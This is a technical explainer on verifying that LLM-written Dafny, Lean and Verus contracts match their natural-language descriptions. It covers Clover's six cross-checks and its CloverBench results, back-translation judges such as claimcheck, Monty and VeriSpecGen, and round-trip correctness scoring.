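A comparison that is too coarse is more dangerous because it merges classes. For example, Clover's five test inputs for maxArray do not distinguish a correct maximum search from the faulty method that looks only at the first and last elements. If the model reliably writes a correct search from the docstring, the faulty method passes on nearly every attempt, as a c0 case does. More inputs would help, since Ravuri and Amarasinghe calculate that two programs that differ on a share δ of inputs agree on m random ones with probability (1 − δ)^m. For δ = 0.2, that is about one in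 three with five inputs and one in 70,000 with fifty.

Formal comparisons can also be too coarse. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) studied equivalence between mathematical statements in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so a stronger prover proves more unrelated pairs equivalent. Under two of four prompts, a language model proved that each statement implied the other for about two in five pairs that differed in meaning. Clover's contracts are less prone to this problem because they are conditions that only some inputs and outputs satisfy, and two such conditions are equivalent only if they allow exactly the same cases.

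### From one check to six

Sun and colleagues do not extend the theorem to the full procedure, because they do not assume that the six checks are independent, and their measurements support this caution. With one attempt per check, multiplying the six separate acceptance rates for correct programs gives 0.59, but Clover's actual acceptance rate was 0.75. The 29 failed checks were concentrated in 15 programs, whereas independent failures would have affected about 24. Sun and colleagues explain that easy programs tend to pass every check.

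This dependence is desirable for correct programs but could be harmful for incorrect ones. If five independent checks each accepted 8% of incorrect programs, about three in a million incorrect programs would pass all five. If all five checks accepted the same programs, the combined rate would still be 8%. The theorem does not determine where a real system falls between these extremes, so the joint rate has to be measured experimentally.

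### Consistent, but with what?

G contains pairs of artifacts that match each other, and its definition does not mention the user. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) treat such agreement as necessary but not sufficient, because repeated translations can settle on the same wrong meaning.

The weather station's program, which reports 9999 after a sensor failure, is an example. Every pair of its artifacts is in G, so the theorem's lower bound applies. The bound rises with l, p_c and c1, and a better model makes Clover more likely to accept the program.

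## How well did Clover separate correct programs from incorrect ones?

Sun and colleagues measured the joint rate in 2023 and 2024, using GPT-4 for both regeneration and judging. They built a benchmark called CloverBench, planted errors in its programs and counted how many of the faulty programs passed all six checks.

### Sixty programs and 240 planted errors

CloverBench has 60 short Dafny programs of the kind found in introductory textbooks, such as binary search, bubble sort and reversing an array. Sun and colleagues wrote them by hand, each with a docstring and a contract, and checked by hand that the three artifacts were correct and consistent. They then made four faulty versions of each program:

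```
docstring changed            contract and code stay correct
contract weakened            docstring and code stay correct
both weakened                docstring and contract still match each other; code stays correct
contract and code changed    they match each other but not the docstring
```

A weakened contract for maxArray, for example, might omit the requirement that m occur in the array. The docstring would be weakened too if it promised only a value no smaller than any element. Amster and colleagues give an example of a contract that fits its code but not its docstring. The docstring describes removing the front element of an array, while the contract describes removing the last one.

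All 240 faulty versions pass Dafny's proof. Sun and colleagues left out code changes that would fail it, as well as the class in which all three artifacts change.

With one attempt per check, Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%), and with ten attempts it accepted 52 (87%). It accepted none of the 240 faulty versions in either setting.

### Which checks did the rejecting?

The next table shows how many of the 60 programs each reconstruction test rejected with one attempt and with ten. The last column shows how many of the 240 faulty versions would have passed with ten attempts if that test had been the only one besides Dafny's proof.

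```
                        correct    docstring  contract   both       contract and   faulty versions
                        programs   changed    weakened   weakened   code changed   let through
contract to code         7 →  3     7 →  3    26 → 16    26 → 21    33 → 27        173
docstring to contract    9 →  7    57 → 54    60 → 60    44 → 30    60 → 60         36
contract to docstring    0 →  0    42 → 34    24 → 13    24 →  4    42 → 27        162
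docstring to code       11 →  4    39 → 37    11 →  4    31 → 18    58 → 55        126
code to docstring        2 →  0    57 → 54     0 →  0    51 → 43    43 → 40        103
```

The paper twice gives 60% beside a count of 24 out of 60. The program-by-program results in its appendix confirm the count, so the percentage should be 40%.

The docstring-to-contract check was by far the strongest of the five, and the only one that used an exact comparison. It rejected every weakened contract and every version in which the contract and code had changed together, even with ten attempts.

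Clover depended heavily on this check to catch weak contracts. With ten attempts, 35 of the 60 versions with a weakened contract passed every other check. The contract-to-code check, which is meant to expose weak contracts, rejected only 16, and three of those came from programs that it also rejected in their correct form. For the other 44, GPT-4 wrote code from the weakened contract that matched the original code on the five test inputs. GPT-4 could evidently still guess what the code was for with the function names hidden.

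The versions with both docstring and contract weakened were the hardest to reject. Their docstring and contract match, so comparing them should find nothing wrong, and the contract-to-docstring check rejected only four of these versions with ten attempts. The error shows only when they are compared with the code, which does more than either requires.

The docstring-to-contract check nevertheless rejected 30 of them. The docstring and contract were consistent by design, so the check rejected these versions because GPT-4 failed to produce a contract that Dafny could prove equivalent to the weak one, not because it detected the planted error. GPT-4 may have written the full contract because the task was familiar, or written invalid Dafny. Ten of these versions had passed every other check, so Clover would have accepted them if GPT-4 had followed the weak docstring literally.

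The code-to-docstring check, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, alone stopped about 16 more versions. It rejected a version only if GPT-4 rejected all thirty docstrings it had written from the code. The contract-to-code check alone stopped another two. In total, about 28 of the 60 versions with both artifacts weakened were one check away from acceptance.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes that models and programmers make on their own. Two further experiments tested Clover on unplanted errors.

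In the first experiment, GPT-4 wrote a contract and code for each CloverBench program from the docstring alone, 20 times per program. Sun and colleagues checked the results by hand. Of the 1,200 attempts, 548 were correct, and 41 of the 60 programs had at least one correct attempt. Clover accepted 490 of the correct attempts and none of the 652 incorrect ones. It accepted at least one correct attempt for 39 of the 60 programs, so nobody had to choose among the 20 attempts for those programs.

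This is encouraging because GPT-4 was checking its own work. If it had often misread a docstring the same way when writing a contract and when regenerating it, some of the 652 should have passed. But the docstrings were precise and the tasks standard, which left less room for shared misreadings. The results also don't show how many of the 652 failed to compile or verify. Dafny would have rejected those without the other five checks.

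The second experiment used the 33 MBPP-DFY-50 programs that remained after the exclusions described earlier. Clover accepted 24, and Sun and colleagues found on inspection that all 24 were correct. Of the nine it rejected, six were faulty and three were correct, so it accepted 24 of the 27 correct programs (89%).

One of the faulty programs is supposed to report whether one sequence occurs inside another. In outline, it looks like this:

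```
postcondition    true  <==  sub occurs somewhere in main

code             if sub is longer than main, return false
                 for each position where sub could start
                     if sub occurs there, set result to true
                 set result to false
```

The arrow means "if". The contract has `true` where `result` belonged, and "true if sub occurs in main" holds whatever the method returns, so the contract requires nothing. Sun and colleagues list the program because of this contract, but the program's code is also wrong. The last line overwrites whatever the loop found, so the method returns false for every input, and Dafny still verifies it.

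Another program tests whether n is a perfect square. When the answer is false, its contract guarantees only that no number whose square is less than n has a square equal to n. That is true of every n, so a method that always returned false would satisfy the contract. Here the code itself is correct. In the other four faulty programs, the precondition excludes inputs that the docstring allows. A method that checks whether an array is sorted, for instance, has a docstring that permits empty arrays and a contract that forbids them. (The text of the paper counts five contradictions of this kind and one weak postcondition, but the printed programs divide four and two.)

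These six errors are good evidence that Clover can find real mistakes in verified programs, including ones people had overlooked, but they are too few to estimate how often Clover would miss a mistake.

Sun and colleagues also ran Clover on 41 correct programs in Verus, a verifier for part of Rust. It accepted 32 with one attempt and 36 with ten. They did not test any faulty Verus programs, so this trial measures only false rejections. Changing the model had a much larger effect than changing the language. When CodeLlama-34b replaced GPT-4 on the Dafny programs, Clover accepted only two of the 60 correct ones.

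With GPT-4 and ten attempts, Clover rejected 16 correct programs across the three collections: eight from CloverBench, three from MBPP-DFY-50 and five in Verus. Fifteen of them failed the docstring-to-contract check. That check also contributes most to rejecting faulty programs, so loosening it to accept more correct programs could let more faulty ones through.

### What zero false acceptances can support

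A test with no false acceptances does not show that the rate is zero. If Clover accepts a faulty program with probability p, and the n tests are independent, it rejects all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05     so     p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n),  or roughly 3/n
```

The bound is about 1.25% for 240 independent tests. But the 240 faulty versions come from only 60 programs. The four versions of each program share most of their text and the same five test inputs, and if a task is difficult for GPT-4, it is likely to do badly on all four. If each program counts as one test, n is 60 and the bound is about 5%.

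Even 60 may overstate the number of independent tests, because the collection includes four programs called triple, triple2, triple3 and triple4, five that swap values and three linear searches. Clover also rejected the correct versions of eight programs with ten attempts, so its rejection of their faulty versions is little evidence that it can tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Without those eight, n is 52 and the bound is nearly 6%.

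The same reasoning applies to the 652 incorrect attempts that GPT-4 wrote from docstrings. If they were independent tests, the bound would be about 0.5%, but they come from 48 programs, so it is about 6%.

The earlier formula for the probability that an accepted program is correct assumed that Clover accepts every correct program. If Clover accepts only a share s of them, the probability is α·s / (α·s + (1 − α)·ε), where α is the share of submitted programs that are correct and ε is the false acceptance rate. With s at 0.87 and ε at its upper bound of 0.05, the probability is about 95% if half of submitted programs are correct and about 66% if one in ten is. The true probabilities could be much higher, since no experiment has found ε to be anywhere near 5%, but the data do not rule out 95% and 66%.

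MBPP-DFY-50 gives a more direct estimate. All 24 programs that Clover accepted were correct, which is compatible with up to about 12% of accepted programs being wrong in a similar mix of programs.

These bounds apply only to the kinds of error in CloverBench, which Sun and colleagues chose. Testing more programs with the same kinds of error would narrow the bounds but would not show how Clover handles other kinds.

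### Short programs on familiar tasks

*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) used a slightly larger release of CloverBench and reports that its 63 programs average about 19 lines. Of these, 24 contain no loop. Programs in DafnyBench, a collection of 782 gathered from the internet, average about 53 lines. A longer program has more details to get wrong and more for a regenerated docstring or contract to reproduce, so both error rates could change with program size, but the experiments don't show by how much.

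The tasks are also familiar. Sun and colleagues wrote the programs themselves, and Dafny is rare, so they expected few of the exact programs to be in GPT-4's training data. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) found about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, compared with 400 million Python files. But GPT-4's training data certainly included binary search and bubble sort in other languages, and Sun and colleagues took its success with incomplete descriptions as a sign of this.

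Familiar tasks probably helped Clover accept correct programs, since GPT-4 could reproduce standard algorithms from memory. The effect of familiarity on incorrect programs is less clear. The contract-to-code check missed a weakened contract when GPT-4 identified the intended task and wrote the usual code. But when GPT-4 identified the task from a weakened docstring and wrote the usual contract, the docstring-to-contract check rejected the program. That verdict was correct, but it depended on GPT-4 filling in what the docstring left out, which it could not do for a private convention like the weather station's 9999.

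### What has changed since GPT-4

Models have become much better at writing Dafny. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) assembled 110 programs, each with a description and test cases, and removed their contracts, loop invariants and other proof steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, running side by side, then tried to restore them, receiving Dafny's error messages after each failure. Within eight attempts, they produced annotations that Dafny verified for 108 programs (98.2%). GPT-4 reached 34.5% with up to ten attempts.

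Faria and colleagues also compared the generated contracts with ones written by experts, and the two were logically equivalent for 106 of the 110 programs. In the other four, the generated contract was consistent with the code but differed from the description. For example, one description of a linear search allowed any position where the value occurs, but the code returned the first such position, and the generated contract required that. The models could see the code, unlike in Clover's docstring-to-contract check.

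They also found that about 27% of GPT-4's outputs contained syntax errors, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Sun and colleagues attributed most of the failures in Clover's three checks that produce code or contracts to invalid Dafny, so with a current model, correct programs should fail those checks much less often. Clover would still have trouble with proofs that Dafny cannot find unaided, as with only_once.

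Results on harder programs have improved too. In DafnyBench, a model receives the code and contract and must add the invariants and assertions Dafny needs for its proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for the strongest single model in a later one. Breen and colleagues reached 92.7% with a system that repairs its own failed attempts. They also gave it contracts for 250 competition problems and had it write both the code and the proof. It succeeded on 56.4%, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5.

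These systems were all given their contracts, so none had to decide whether a contract matched its description. For C programs, *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that models often failed to write contracts that were both provable and faithful, so checks based on those contracts rejected many correct programs. The checks were also less reliable than a language model reasoning informally about the code. The progress in Dafny may therefore not carry over to every language.

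Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the full six-check procedure with a current model, but later studies have reused parts of it. Banerjee and colleagues gave models the code and contracts from CloverBench and had them write only the proof annotations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on every program. Amster and colleagues used the benchmark to compare docstrings with contracts, but left out the versions in which both are weakened. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) adapts the idea of translating back and comparing for use on single assertions.

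A rerun with a newer model would probably accept more than 52 of the 60 correct programs, but it is less certain that it would still reject all 240 faulty versions. A stricter judge should catch more of the versions with a weakened docstring and contract. However, a model that follows a weak docstring faithfully would regenerate the weak contract, so more of these versions would pass the docstring-to-contract check. CloverBench is also public now, so a newer model may have been trained on the correct programs. A fair test would need new programs, preferably with errors planted by someone who didn't design the checks.

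## How reliably can a model tell whether a contract says what the description asks?

A language model can compare a docstring with a contract in two ways. In direct judging, the model reads both texts and judges whether they agree. In blind back-translation, which Clover uses in its contract-to-docstring check, a model first translates the contract into English without seeing the docstring. A judge then compares the translation with the docstring.

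```
direct judging            docstring + contract     ->  judge       ->  yes or no

blind back-translation    contract                 ->  translator  ->  English account
                          docstring + account      ->  judge       ->  yes or no
```

Amster and colleagues chose back-translation for claimcheck because they suspect that the docstring biases a direct judge. After processing "sort a list", a model may interpret the contract as describing sorting and report a condition that isn't there. Instructions to the model may not remove this bias, but a translator that never receives the docstring avoids it. Amster and colleagues cite research on other tasks in which model judges favoured an answer because of its position or because the judge had generated it.

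With this extra step, the judge receives only a translation of the contract, so it cannot detect when the translator leaves out a condition.

### One wrong index

Both the strength and the weakness of the method are visible in one of claimcheck's examples, a faulty contract from CloverBench:

```
method           remove_front, which takes an array a and returns an array c
docstring        remove the front element of a and return the result as c
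precondition     a.Length > 0
postcondition    a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

In Dafny, `a[i..j]` means the elements from position i up to but not including j. For the array `[5, 7, 9]`, the docstring calls for `[7, 9]`, but the contract requires `[5, 7]`. The correct slice is `a[1..]`. The contract looks plausible because it describes an array one element shorter than the original, and Dafny will verify any code that drops the last element.

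The translator wrote that c contains the elements of a from index 0 to a.Length - 1, and added in brackets that this means "all elements except the last one". The judge rejected the contract because the docstring describes removing the first element, not the last.

The explanation in brackets mattered because "from index 0 to a.Length - 1" could easily describe the whole array, whose positions run from 0 to n − 1 when its length is n. Without the explanation, the judge would have had to work from an ambiguous sentence, with no contract to check it against.

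### Pairs that a judge cannot pass by spotting edits

To measure how well such judges do, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs, each with an English description and a formal statement. Of these, 1,854 are faithful and 1,380 are defective. The 362 Dafny pairs come from CloverBench. The others come from PutnamBench, a collection of mathematics competition problems with versions in three languages for machine-checked proofs: Lean (1,296 pairs), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656).

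The defective pairs are correct pairs that someone damaged. If all the faithful pairs were untouched originals, a judge could get a perfect score by looking for signs of editing, without understanding either text. To prevent this, the benchmark includes 1,029 faithful pairs in which the formal side has new wording but the same meaning. A method that swaps two integers, with inputs X and Y and outputs x and y, shows the difference:

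```
original     ensures x == Y
             ensures y == X

rewrite      ensures (x == Y) && (y == X)      same meaning, so still faithful

defective    ensures x == X                    returns both values unchanged
             ensures y == Y
```

On the Dafny pairs, a judge that accepted only unedited contracts would now accept the 62 originals and wrongly reject all 118 rewrites.

A rewrite may accidentally change the meaning, so each one needs a justification. Dafny and Lean proved each rewrite in their own languages equivalent to its original. The rewrites in Isabelle and Rocq follow general laws of logic, such as the rule that two negations cancel out.

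The benchmark's measure is macro recall:

```
recall on faithful pairs      share of the faithful pairs that the judge accepts
recall on defective pairs     share of the defective pairs that the judge rejects
macro recall                  the mean of these two
```

A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50. So does one that guesses at random, on average.

### What claimcheck gained

In the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the back-translations and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. Sonnet was also the direct judge, in two versions. The basic version received the description and the formal statement and answered yes or no. The other also received hints, which listed rewrites that leave the meaning unchanged and mismatches to look for. Claimcheck's judge had the same hints.

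```
macro recall                Dafny    Lean    Isabelle    Rocq
direct judge                 84.0    79.7      81.5      79.6
direct judge with hints      88.9    83.2      85.3      83.0
claimcheck                   93.1    87.9      91.3      88.0
```

On Dafny, hints alone account for more than half of the improvement over the basic judge. Without the middle row, all of the improvement would appear to come from back-translation.

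The basic judge wrongly rejected about 20% of the faithful Dafny contracts and missed a quarter of the defective pairs in which the docstring had been altered. With hints, it wrongly rejected about 26 of the 180 faithful pairs and wrongly accepted about 14 of the 182 defective ones. Claimcheck reduced these numbers to about 15 and 10. It corrected 24 of the hinted judge's errors and made nine new ones, a difference that chance would produce about 1.4% of the time.

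If one contract in ten is defective to begin with, then at claimcheck's Dafny rates, about 0.7% of the contracts it accepts would be defective and about 44% of those it rejects would be faithful. Anyone reviewing the rejections would therefore spend much of their time on false alarms. Both figures assume that natural mistakes are as easy to recognize as planted ones.

### Where the gain comes from

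Amster and colleagues also changed one part of claimcheck at a time. On the Dafny pairs, macro recall changed as follows:

```
claimcheck                                                     93.1
    with some of the hints withheld                            92.3
    with a translator that also reads the docstring            90.1
    with a judge that also reads the contract                  91.7
        the same judge, without any back-translation           86.7
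```

Giving the translator the docstring as well is the most direct test of the bias argument. Doing so lowered recall on defective pairs by 6.0 to 8.8 points across the four languages, while recall on faithful pairs held steady or rose. This pattern would be expected if the translator's descriptions had shifted toward the docstring. Macro recall changed less, by at most 3.0 points.

Back-translation helped even when the judge could also read the contract. Removing it from that version lowered performance by 2.8 to 6.0 points, depending on the language. Back-translation seems to help partly by removing differences in form. The translator has instructions to ignore structure that carries no meaning, such as a double negation, so two equivalent contracts should produce similar English. A judge that also reads the contract sees those differences again, and it rejected faithful pairs more often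 in all four languages.

Withholding some of the hints made almost no difference, so the list was not simply an answer key for the benchmark's rewrites.

The next experiment replaced the judge. It used the version of claimcheck whose judge also reads the contract. These are the Dafny results:

```
judge                  direct    direct with hints    with back-translation
Gemini 3.7 Flash        91.4           95.6                   95.3
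Claude Sonnet 4.6       84.0           88.9                   91.7
DeepSeek V4 Pro         75.1           80.3                   81.3
GPT-5.6 Luna            69.0           84.0                   87.6
```

With Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, back-translation scored within a point of direct judging with hints in every language, higher in some and lower in others. Weaker judges could gain much more. On the Lean pairs, DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 55.2 with hints to 82.2 with back-translation, but its reasoning mode was off, which may have made it unusually weak.

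A single well-instructed call to Gemini also outscored the full claimcheck procedure with Sonnet on Dafny, 95.6 to 93.1. A better judge can therefore improve accuracy more than a better procedure. Blind comparison might still help Gemini a little, because the version in which the judge sees only English worked better for Sonnet but was not tested with Gemini. However, a score above 95 leaves little room for improvement, and Amster and colleagues suspect that their benchmark is too easy to separate good systems. The English account may also be useful to people who cannot read contracts.

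### An earlier test that back-translation lost

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had already compared the two designs in *Mathesis* and found the opposite. They used Lean statements that language models had written for problems from China's national college entrance exam, so the errors were natural. People labelled each statement as faithful or not. DeepSeek-V3 did all the translating and judging.

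Direct judging had a precision of 73% and a recall of 100%, where precision is the share of accepted statements that are faithful and recall is the share of faithful statements accepted. Back-translation had a precision of 93% and a recall of only 50%. On the F1 score, which combines the two, direct judging won by 0.85 to 0.65. Converting the percentages into counts shows what each design got wrong:

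```
for every 100 faithful statements     faithful accepted    unfaithful accepted
direct judging                              100                  about 37
back-translation                             50                  about 4
condition-by-condition rating                89                  about 6
```

Whether back-translation really lost depends on the purpose. F1 gives no credit for correctly rejecting a statement, and cross-checking needs above all to avoid false acceptances. But a check that rejects half of all correct work is hardly practical either. (The text of *Mathesis* describes the low recall as missed inconsistencies, but the figures mean that back-translation turned away faithful statements.)

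The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. The direct judge in *Mathesis* had detailed criteria and instructions to reason step by step, while claimcheck's basic judge had neither. Claimcheck's comparison prompt included a list of harmless differences and a plain question about whether the two texts express the same guarantee. Amster and colleagues had changed this prompt before their evaluation; the original instructed the judge to be strict and to prefer flagging a mismatch. A strict judge without that list may well reject a faithful statement because the translation words it differently. In their work on statutes, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett avoid comparing English texts by formalizing the back-translation again and having a solver compare the two formal versions.

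The third row of the table is LeanScorer, the method Yu and colleagues proposed. In one call, the model lists the conditions and conclusions in the problem. In another, it compares each of them with the Lean statement and rates it as a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major one. One major inconsistency reduces the total score to zero, while minor ones lower it gradually. This is still direct judging, since the model sees both texts, but it has to rate every item rather than give a general impression.

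An item-by-item check can still miss whether the items fit together correctly. Some models wrote Lean statements that contained all the right conditions but whose final goal was `True`, which needs no proof. A few of these passed LeanScorer because every item on its list appeared somewhere in the statement.

### Clauses, tests and a question for the user

Monty, the tool presented in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, combines back-translation with an item-by-item comparison. It turns English sentences about Java methods into executable postconditions. A model writes five candidates for each sentence, and Monty gives each candidate two scores.

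Monty's conformance score measures how well a candidate contract agrees with the English description. A model translates the candidate back into English, and a judge checks whether every clause of the original appears in the translation and whether the translation adds anything of substance. The judge, which also receives the method's documentation and signature, gives a score between −1 for a contradiction and 1 for a perfect match. Monty repeats the judgment eight times and discards candidates whose average is below 0.6.

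The validity score comes from running the code. Monty checks that the candidate compiles, then uses a test generator to check whether evaluating it ever causes an error and whether it holds for the method's actual behaviour. A candidate that fails these tests may still be a good translation, because the code or the user's description of it may be wrong. Monty therefore keeps the best-conforming candidate that passes the tests and the best-conforming one that fails them.

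One example concerns the `add` method of Java's ArrayList, which inserts an element at a given position. The English sentence states that, if the index is valid, the value at that index after the insertion will be the inserted element. One candidate required the index to be less than the old size of the list, which excludes insertion at the very end. The judge noticed and gave it 0.525, so Monty discarded it. Two other candidates both scored a perfect 1.0:

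```
candidate A     the stored element equals the inserted one, or both are null
candidate B     get(index).equals(element)
```

The two candidates differ only when the inserted element is `null`, Java's marker for the absence of a value. Candidate B then calls `equals` on `null`, which causes an error. The English sentence doesn't mention null, so comparing clauses could not have distinguished the candidates. The test generator found the difference by running them.

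When two candidates remain, Monty shows the user a concrete case where they give different results, here the insertion of null, and the user says whether the intended postcondition holds. This is easier than deciding which of two formulas is right. In the experiments, a program that had the correct postcondition answered in place of the user, so the results don't show how well people would do. With the open model GPT-oss, only 15 of the 541 tasks led to a question where one of the two candidates was correct, and Monty then chose the correct one in 13.

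The 541 tasks come from 22 Java classes. The main set has 416 tasks with descriptions that a model wrote from the correct postconditions, and a smaller set has 39 descriptions written by a person. The table compares a model's first answer with the answers that Monty was willing to return:

```

first answer    returned answers    tasks

correct         correct             answered
Qwen2.5-Coder, main set                   75.0%            91.6%           344 of 416
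GPT-oss, main set                         85.3%            92.8%           402 of 416
Qwen2.5-Coder, human descriptions         64.1%            85.2%            27 of 39
GPT-oss, human descriptions               74.4%            86.8%            38 of 39
```

For Qwen2.5-Coder, the weaker model, most of the improvement comes from declining to answer. On the main set, its correct postconditions rose only from 312 to 315, and it withheld an answer on 72 tasks. This is still useful in a screening system, which can pass the unanswered tasks to a person. Stronger models gained less. On a subset of 96 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 90.6% to 92.6%.

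The English comparison contributed only modestly to these results. For candidates that GPT-oss had both written and judged, a randomly chosen correct candidate scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 62.2% of the time with direct judging, 61.0% with simple back-translation and 65.9% with Monty's two-way comparison. Chance is 50%. Simple back-translation again had no advantage over direct judging. These figures look poor beside claimcheck's, but the tasks are harder in one respect, because GPT-oss had to recognize its own errors.

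Monty did worst on 66 tasks whose descriptions were deliberately false or misleading. Only 61.3% of the answers returned by GPT-oss were correct, and only 22.7% of those returned by Qwen2.5-Coder. The models tended to write postconditions that looked valid instead of the false ones the descriptions stated, apparently because they relied more on what sensible code usually does than on the text.

### Contradictions, omissions and small changes of strength

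In these studies, models are good at recognizing contradictions between a description and a contract. They are less reliable when the contract omits a requirement or states one slightly too weakly or too strongly.

Claimcheck's Rocq pairs are mostly contradictions, since 83% of the defective ones state the exact opposite of the original. The published scores imply that claimcheck rejected about 98% of the defective Rocq pairs. On Lean it rejected only 88.4%. Of the three proof languages, only Lean has subtler errors such as a changed number or a "less than" that has become "at most", and these make up about half of its defective pairs. If claimcheck caught the other half as often as in Rocq, it caught only about 80% of the subtle ones. By the same reasoning, the direct judge with hints caught about 92% of them. (A few of these edits may not have changed the meaning at all, in which case accepting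 them was right.)

In Lean, back-translation therefore seems to make small errors harder to see, even though it improves the overall score. The judge can compare a number or an inequality only if the English translation preserves it. The Dafny pairs also include subtle errors, such as the wrong index in remove_front, but there claimcheck missed slightly fewer defective pairs than the direct judge with hints. Letting the judge read the Lean statement as well would raise recall on the defective pairs to between 92% and 94%, going by the published scores, but the judge would also reject more faithful pairs. That could be a good trade for a system in which false acceptances matter most.

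The best evidence on omissions comes from running contracts instead of reading them. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, had models write contracts in Verus for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. They converted the contracts into code that accepts or rejects particular inputs and outputs, then ran it on the site's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex also judged its own contracts directly, with the problem statement and a few of the tests in view. Of its contracts, 527 compiled:

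```
                      passed every test    failed a test
judge accepted               310                 49
judge rejected                26                142
```

The judge missed 49 of the 191 contracts that failed a test, or about 26%. Its macro recall was 83.3, almost the same as the basic direct judge's score on claimcheck's Dafny pairs, although here the errors were natural and the problems harder. The true miss rate may differ somewhat, because passing the tests doesn't prove that a contract is faithful.

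About 109 of the 191 faulty contracts accepted every valid input and correct output in the tests, but also accepted something they should have rejected. In one problem, the two numbers in each pair had to have no common divisor greater than 1, but the contract required only that they not both be even, so it allowed 3 and 6. In another, the task was to choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area, but the contract required only that they form a rectangle.

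Agarwal and colleagues could also test the model's ordinary Python code for 187 of the problems with a faulty contract. The model solved 153 of them in Python, so lack of understanding does not explain most of these failures.

An omission is hard to notice because nothing in the contract conflicts with the description. In the rectangle example, everything in the contract is true of a correct answer. The judge has to start from the description and look for each requirement in the contract, which is why LeanScorer and Monty compare item by item. That helps less with the divisor example, where the contract does have a condition on each pair and the judge must also notice that it is too weak. A test with the numbers 3 and 6 shows that it is.

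*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the list of requirements with tests of this kind. The researchers consider it unreliable to have a model judge a whole contract directly. In their system, VeriSpecGen, a model splits the description into requirements and generates tests for each, including wrong outputs that the contract should reject. Lean then tries to determine by proof whether the contract accepts or rejects each test case correctly. If Lean cannot decide, a model judges only that test.

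One example is a function that returns the most frequent element of a list, with a rule for ties. In the list `[1, 2]`, both elements occur once, and the rule makes 1 the right answer. The first version of the contract also accepted 2, because it required only that no element occur more often than the result. The failed test was for the tie rule, so the system reported that rule to the model as missing and had it repair that part of the contract.

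With Claude Opus 4.5, VeriSpecGen scored 86.6% on the contract-writing task of Verina, a benchmark of programming problems in Lean. It beat simpler methods by up to 31.8 points, and splitting up the description contributed more than any other component. But if the model overlooks the rule for ties when it lists the requirements, the system generates no tests for that rule, and only a later round of tests designed to break the contract might expose the gap. Ye and colleagues also need a program that supplies the correct outputs, and a language model writes one if none exists.

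## How much can be checked from the description and the code alone?

Most software has documentation and code but no formal contract. Without a contract, the docstring and code can only be checked against each other, so Dafny's proof and the exact comparison of contracts are no longer possible. Two of Clover's six checks can still be run: writing code from the docstring and writing a docstring from the code.

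Sun and colleagues expected a version with only these two checks to find some inconsistencies but not to ensure correctness, because docstrings are not precise enough. For example, if the docstring of maxArray doesn't mention empty arrays, it is compatible with both a program that crashes on an empty array and a program that returns zero.

Their measurements allow a rough estimate of how well the two checks would work on their own. With ten attempts, the checks would have accepted 56 of the 60 correct programs, four more than the full procedure. The docstring and the code disagree in 180 of the faulty versions, and the checks would have accepted at most 28 of these. At most five of the 28 would have had wrong code, since in the others the docstring is at fault. This is a respectable result, but ordinary documentation is rarely as complete as CloverBench's docstrings.

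### From code to English and back

In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) have a model describe a piece of code in English and then write new code from its own description. The new code counts as equivalent to the old if it passes the project's unit tests, which run code on fixed inputs and compare the results with expected ones. They designed the method to compare language models without paying people to write benchmark problems, so the score rates the model, not the program.

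For a piece of code x, the score is:

```
RTC(x)  =  E over y ~ M(x)  [  E over x' ~ M⁻¹(y)  [ sim(x', x) ]  ]

M            the model describing code
M⁻¹          the model writing code from a description
E            the average over samples
sim(x', x)   1 if x' passes all the unit tests for x, otherwise 0
```

In the experiments, the model wrote three descriptions of each piece of code and one program from each description, so a piece could score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

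Across seven models, the average round-trip score on HumanEval correlated at 0.96 with the share of problems the models solved in the ordinary way. The correlation was the same on ARCADE, a collection of data-science tasks. Round-trip scores were lower than ordinary solve rates because a model has to both describe and write code correctly. DeepSeek-Coder 33B solved 75.6% of the HumanEval problems but had a round-trip score of 40.2%. Allamanis and colleagues then applied the method to 58 open-source Python projects and found large differences between them. Gemini Pro did very well on a repository of textbook algorithms and worst on jedi, a library that analyses Python code.

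A vague description can get too high a score when the surrounding code reveals the task, as descriptive function names did in Clover. The model can then write the right code whatever the description contains. Allamanis and colleagues measure this effect by replacing the description with "TODO: Implement." and subtracting the resulting score from the original one. The difference was 30.4 percentage points for DeepSeek-Coder but −0.2 for PaLM 2-S, the weakest model, whose descriptions therefore contributed nothing.

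An over-literal description can also inflate the score, because a model that copies the code into its description can copy it back out and get a perfect score. A limit of 128 characters per description makes this harder. A literal description can still be incomplete. In one example, the code adjusts a count only when a list of recent items is full. Of the three descriptions, one went through the operations almost line by line but left out that condition, and another was wrong. The third included the condition and led to working code, so the score was 1/3.

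A more basic limitation of the loop as a check on a program is that it doesn't use the author's docstring. Given the faulty maxArray that returns the larger of the first and last elements, a model could describe exactly that behaviour, rebuild it and score 1. Clover's docstring-to-code check avoids this by starting from the docstring that the program is supposed to satisfy.

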